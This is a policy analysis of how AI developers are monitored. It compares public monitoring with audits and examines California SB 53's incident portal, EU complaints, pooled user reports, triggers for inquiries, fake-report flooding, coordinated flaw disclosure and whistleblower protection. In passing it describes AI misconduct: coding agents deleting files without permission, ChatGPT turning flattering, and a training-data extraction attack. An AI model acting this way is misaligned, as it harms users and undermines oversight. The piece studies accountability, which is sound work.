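| Are the model's weights secure? | Almost nothing before a theft becomes known | Weaknesses in protection, though not proof that nobody has stolen them |
| How does a model behave before release? | Only what the developer discloses | A good deal, if the auditor can test early versions |
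| What are the company's internal agents doing? | Only what an outside victim notices or the developer admits | Past behaviour from logs; current behaviour only with continuous monitoring |
| Has a product changed since its last test? | Visible changes in its answers | Whether the tested and released models match |
| Is the company deceiving its auditor? | Occasionally, if public evidence contradicts the report | Not reliably at AAL-1 or AAL-2 |

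Public monitoring is clearly sufficient only for checking whether developers published the documents they promised. For assessing harm to users, public monitoring and formal audits each provide something the other lacks. Checking security, unreleased models and internal agents requires inside access, and an audit that only reviews documents will not provide enough of it.

### How public reports could direct audits and check them

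Illinois already has part of what it needs to connect public monitoring with formal audits. The state must create a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, a term the act defines about as narrowly as SB 53 does. Officials must review developers' reports, but they only "may review" those from the public. The act also doesn't require anyone to pass public reports to the auditor. The state could send auditors every credible report about a developer and require the auditors to state in the audit what they did about the serious ones.

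Auditors could then supply the numbers that outsiders lack. In an invented example, users post 40 cases of a coding agent deleting files without permission. The auditor draws a random sample of 20,000 of the agent's 50 million tasks from the company's logs and finds six such deletions. That suggests about 15,000 cases overall, or roughly one post for every 375 deletions. With only six cases in the sample, the true total could plausibly be from about 5,500 to 33,000, but even the lower figure would show that the 40 posted cases were not isolated accidents.

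If auditors spent the whole audit following up complaints, they would look only where the public already has. To avoid this, they could set aside part of their time in advance for random samples and for risks that no outsider can see. This would address most of the concern that public monitoring distracts auditors.

After an audit, the public can repeat some of its checks with little effort. If an auditor reports that a chatbot refuses to give instructions for a certain crime, anyone can test this by asking for them. A user who gets the instructions has found either a mistake in the audit or a change in the product since. To tell which, outsiders need to know the version and settings that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions change. Users could be the first to notice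 such a change.

AVERI had good reason to hide its test questions from Google, but nobody else can repeat a test without the questions or a score. Testers could publish each set of questions and its results once they stop using it, and keep a new set secret for the next audit. MLCommons, the industry group that supplied AVERI's questions, already builds its test so that it can rotate the questions.

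The public can't repeat a check on the security of model weights or on agents that work only inside the company. A second auditor has to repeat those checks, with the same access as the first and without being chosen by the developer, as in Gujarat. The developer would have to keep the logs and the tested version of the model until the second audit, because a model can change within days and the second auditor could otherwise be testing a different version.

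## What turns a public report into a consequence?

Anyone who thinks an AI model has caused a disaster can report it to the state of California, but the state doesn't have to read the report. Most public reports that led to a change in an AI product had spread widely on social media or had the support of an organisation. A formal channel is supposed to help people without that attention or support by getting their reports to someone who can check them and act on them.

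### A portal with no duty to read

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs the incident-reporting portal that SB 53 requires. Developers and members of the public can submit reports there confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. An ordinary user can provide the date and description. Explaining why the event qualifies is much harder, because most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. An outsider also usually has no way of knowing whether internal use was involved.

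As in Illinois, the emergency office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. SB 53's reporting section does not require the office to acknowledge a public report, reply to it, or send it to anyone else. The office can forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a report that stays in the emergency office can't lead to a fine.

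Outsiders also can't check what the office does with the reports, which are exempt from public records requests. Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with anonymised totals, but only for incidents it has reviewed. If 200 people sent in reports and the office reviewed ten, the summary could leave out the other 190 and still be accurate. CalMatters points out that the summary also won't identify the AI models involved.

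California does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the portal. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold for a report. He did not give a number, according to the rough transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow acknowledged that the public knew about that summer's incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Mission Local reports that Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

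Even a count of zero would be hard to interpret, because SB 53 covers so few events. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

There is a reasonable case for letting officials choose which public reports to read, because an overworked office that had to review everything might review everything badly. The expert group whose work shaped SB 53 warned that governments may struggle to define an "adverse event" and to pay for enough staff to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly warns that developers' quarterly risk summaries could become a formality unless the office analyses them and shares what it learns.

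But the state could require much less than a full review. It could acknowledge every report, have someone spend a few minutes sorting it, and publish how many it received, reviewed and passed on. Publishing the totals would also restore a little of the pressure lost when reports are confidential. Chinese regulators did more about polluting factories when the complaint was public.

The law may soon change. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California in August 2026 to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training and testing a model. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an AI executive who thinks the extra cost could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor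 of California, 2026) announced recommendations that included wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts the method for triaging incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. Wider reporting would make that choice more important because the office would have more to sort.

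### Complaints in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks whether products are safe and legal, even if nobody has been hurt. The regulator must take complaints into account and handle them under a set procedure, but the act doesn't entitle the person who complained to a decision. EU data protection law is stronger on this point because it lets people go to court if a regulator doesn't update them on their complaint within three months. Many EU countries also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the regulators that would receive AI Act complaints.

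The European Commission's AI Office is the main supervisor of the general-purpose models underneath many AI products. Under the EU AI Act, only companies that build their own products on a model have a specific right to complain to the office about the model's developer. Users can still write to the office without that right.

In November 2025, the AI Office opened a separate online whistleblowing tool for people who work for or with a model developer. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and then answer questions through a secure inbox, which is useful because an anonymous tip often lacks a detail that the investigator needs. Since August 2, 2026, EU whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

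### Pooling reports from many users

Neither California's portal nor a single European complaint is well suited to a harm that becomes visible only across many cases. One rejected loan application proves very little about a bank's algorithm, but 500 rejections might show that it treats one group worse than another. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system for finding such patterns. It has three steps:

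1. People affected by one particular AI system report specific experiences with it.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
3. If a pattern meets a certain condition, the administrator takes a corresponding action.

The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or a campaign group. A developer knows when it changed the product and can fix it directly, but it can also ignore the results. An outsider can't fix the product and has little information beyond the reports, but it can go to the press or to court. An organisation that uses the system may not be able to fix the product, but it can change how its staff use it. If doctors kept reporting that an AI note-taking tool made mistakes about complications in pregnancy, a hospital could tell maternity staff to stop relying on it while the supplier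 worked on the problem.

Incident databases do little of this pooling. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI that met their definition and was in mainstream use in 2025.

Dai and colleagues take the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System as their model. US health agencies use it to collect reports of possible side effects. The agencies look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and don't treat any single report as proof. After Covid-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, and researchers later used the pooled reports to show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

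Dai and colleagues contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The bureau sends each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which has to respond. That can help the customer, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from studying the complaints as a whole, although academics have found troubling patterns in them. Their assessment may be too harsh, since the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. California, by contrast, doesn't have to get an answer for people who use its portal or look for patterns in their reports.

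Social media sometimes pools reports by accident. When ChatGPT became too flattering in April 2025, likes and reposts on X quickly showed OpenAI that many people had the same complaint. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not respond as decisively. That problem was harder to fix than a bad update, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the form of the evidence also mattered, because long personal stories on Reddit did not form an obvious pattern the way thousands of short posts did.

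Pooled figures are also harder to dismiss than anecdotes. Dai and colleagues describe Fairfare, a project that collected pay records from rideshare drivers and produced statistics that influenced legislation. A similar project by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to flag YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the findings had led it to change anything.

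### When should a cluster trigger an inquiry?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office normally receives four reports a week of a certain coding agent deleting files without permission. Some weeks will bring seven or eight by chance. If reports arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a week, the chance of at least *k* in one week is

P(*k* or more) = 1 − Σ<sub>*i* < *k*</sub> e<sup>−*λ*</sup>*λ*<sup>*i*</sup> ÷ *i*!

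With *λ* = 4, the chance of ten or more reports is about 0.8 percent. Even a chance that small matters when the office is watching many products and many kinds of fault. If it tracked 50 of them, each with the same average, it would make 2,600 weekly comparisons a year. The table shows the results for three different triggers.

| Reports in a week that trigger an inquiry | False alarms a year | Chance of noticing within a week if the true rate triples |
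|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 133 | 91% |
| 10 | About 21 | 76% |
| 12 | About 2 | 54% |

A trigger of 10 looks reasonable if each first inquiry takes a day or two. A trigger of 12 would save staff time but miss almost half of the real problems in their first week, though it would probably catch most of them by the second.

The calculation depends on knowing the normal rate, which changes with use. If the number of programmers using the agent doubled and its reliability stayed the same, the office should expect eight reports a week, and ten or more would arrive in about 28 percent of weeks. Vaccine officials can compare reports with the number of doses, but an AI office would need usage figures from the developer, and getting them could be the first task of any inquiry.

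Reports also aren't always independent. A newspaper story about one deleted database can prompt 30 people to report something that happened to them months ago. The office can reduce this problem by counting reports by event date instead of submission date.

A single credible report should be enough to start an inquiry when the alleged harm is very serious, such as agents breaking into a hospital's network. If checking a report costs $1,000 and a prompt inquiry into a real case would prevent $10 million of damage, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance that the report is true exceeds one in 10,000.

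### Organised false reports

Anyone who knows the trigger can try to set it off. A company could file fake reports about a competitor, or activists could file them about a company they dislike. Flooding the channel can also bury real reports, which might benefit a developer with many against it.

A US government website has had a similar problem with fake submissions. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies generated about 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people without their consent. One college student submitted more than seven million opposing it.

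Triage can make this kind of attack much less effective. The office could ask reporters to confirm an email address or phone number, then count people instead of messages. It could also ask for evidence hard to fake, such as a shared link to the conversation or the agent's log of its actions, and try to reproduce the fault. Software can catch copied text, though language models now make it easy to write a thousand differently worded complaints.

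Random checks are harder to defeat. In the file-deletion example, suppose a competitor adds 20 fake reports to the usual four, bringing the total well above any of the triggers. If staff contact eight of the 24 reporters at random and ask for logs, they should find only one or two genuine cases. That suggests about four of the 24 reports are real, the same as in a normal week. This works only if people with genuine complaints respond, so staff should follow up with anyone who doesn't reply before treating the silence as evidence of a fake report.

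Identity checks may discourage reports from people who are afraid of their employer. The office could still accept anonymous reports but leave them out of the automatic count and judge them on their evidence. Whatever the rules, reaching the trigger should lead only to an inquiry. If it led straight to a fine or a public accusation, people would have far more reason to file fake reports.

### Disclosing a flaw before publishing it

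Researchers who test AI models for weaknesses need a different channel. They may have a single flaw that they can demonstrate, and publishing it immediately could help criminals. In 2023, a team found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published about 90 days later, giving the company time to respond.

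Software companies have handled security flaws this way for decades, but AI developers have been less consistent. When OpenAI began paying for reports of security bugs in April 2023, it excluded ways of getting a model to say harmful things. Longpre and colleagues proposed a more complete system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). In outline, it works like this:

1. A researcher who follows agreed rules, such as not harming users or exposing their data, finds a flaw.
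2. The researcher fills in a standard report that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw, and describes who could be harmed.
3. The developer accepts the report under a programme that covers safety and social harms as well as security, and promises not to sue or ban researchers who kept to the rules.
4. A coordination centre passes the report to other companies whose models may have the same flaw.
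5. The developers get a limited time to fix it, after which the researcher can publish.

Researchers need this legal promise, known as a safe harbour, because testing often breaks a product's terms of use. Without it, a careful researcher may lose an account or face a lawsuit. These risks do less to deter a criminal who is willing to use a false name. A company's voluntary safe harbour depends on how the company interprets its own rules, so a protection written into law would be more reliable.

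The coordination centre deals with flaws shared by several companies' products, which are a more serious problem in AI than in most software. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on several others, and many products run on the same few models. If a researcher tells only one developer, the rest stay exposed, and publishing the flaw then alerts attackers to all of them.

Dai and colleagues regard flaw disclosure as complementary to their own proposal, which pools reports. Flaw disclosure resolves problems one at a time and mostly serves experts, so it would not reveal that an algorithm rejects too many applicants from one group. Pooling reports would be a slow way to handle a dangerous flaw that one expert can already reproduce. Both systems also depend on people outside the company being able to see the fault.

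### What insiders can reveal

Employees can see problems that users and outside researchers can't, including ignored warnings and safeguards that were documented but never put in place. But they can lose their jobs for talking about these problems, and until 2024 some people leaving OpenAI risked losing a large amount of money if they did.

In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left without signing, said the shares were worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

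OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company. It also dropped that promise from its standard exit paperwork.

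That is one of the clearest cases of publicity changing a developer's internal rules. The change came quickly partly because the documents were hard to dispute, and probably also because the rules affected staff OpenAI needed to keep. But the change removed a penalty for speaking without adding any protection. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to allow criticism and set up anonymous channels for raising concerns. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to do so.

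SB 53 gives employees in California some of the missing protection. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law together protect any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a false public statement about safety or a failure to follow the company's framework. "Covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken.

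Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* claims that the law protects only people who report catastrophic risks. The institute's broader reading is more convincing because the general law already covers reports of any suspected violation, and SB 53 created new duties that a company can violate.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell the board about the reports every quarter. If an employer retaliates, the employee can sue, and the law shifts part of the burden of proof to the company.

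The gaps are still large:

- **Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection under SB 53**, though developers rely on both for safety testing. An earlier draft did protect contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified and weakened other safeguards.
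- **The danger must be enormous.** It has to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers serious danger to one person.
- **The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000**, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.
- **The law does not explicitly protect going to the press or the public**, even when the danger is imminent. EU law does in some circumstances, including when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

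If an engineer at OpenAI had believed in June 2026 that colleagues were wrong to let the hacking test continue after an alert, her legal protection for reporting it would have depended on what she suspected. If she had good reason to think the company was breaking its safety framework, she could have told the attorney general and been protected. If she merely thought her colleagues were careless, to be protected she would have needed to be a covered employee with reasonable grounds for fearing a catastrophe. She would have had to make that judgement before the attack on Hugging Face began, and probably without a lawyer.

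Even a well-protected employee needs someone competent to report to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* gives preliminary results from a survey of AI company insiders, very few of whom trusted the government to act on a report quickly and knowledgeably. One said they would not currently approach a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger that breaks no law, and that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change what it does. So an employee could report a catastrophic risk to the right official, and that official might be unable to act on it.

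### What watching can cost

A large company can't fire its outside critics, but it can make their work expensive. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business.

Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode who later disputed OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework, said a sheriff's deputy came to his house with a subpoena while he was having dinner with his wife. OpenAI wanted his private messages, including those with California legislators, about SB 53, a bill Encode was helping to promote. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had in effect asked his group for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had spoken to about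 the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, so it was reasonable to ask who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both said they had no funding from Musk.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about money from Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Its need for messages about a state safety bill is much less clear. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the requests were likely to discourage the people watchdogs depend on. A current employee who learns that a company has demanded a watchdog's list of contacts will hesitate to call the watchdog. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying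 so.

Platforms can also cut off the data outsiders need. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ended free access to the interface researchers used to collect posts, and its packages for large users started at about $42,000 a month. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists had used to see what was spreading on Facebook, and most newsrooms did not qualify for its replacement. The Loss of Control Observatory gets its cases from posts on X, so X could end that work by raising its prices or changing its rules.

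X has also taken researchers to court. In 2023, it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported on hate speech on the platform. X argued that the group had breached its terms in collecting data and had driven away advertisers. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. The group later estimated how many sexual images of children Grok had produced. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. No American regulator has the power to fine a platform for that.

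Few people will pay for the monitoring of AI developers, so many groups depend on a small number of donors, some with ties to the industry. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. This connection gives a company with a poor grade an easy way to dismiss the ranking. It doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, since an independent panel awards the grades and other evaluators also rate Anthropic's safety work fairly highly.

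Experts also move between the organizations that monitor AI developers and the developers themselves. According to Ziosi, among the people who worked on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53, one has since joined California's emergency office, one is now at Anthropic, one is at OpenAI and two are at Coefficient Giving. The emergency office needs staff who understand frontier AI, and it will find many of them in this small group of experts. A watchdog that wants its criticism of a developer to be taken seriously should at least publish its funders and its staff's links to the companies it covers.
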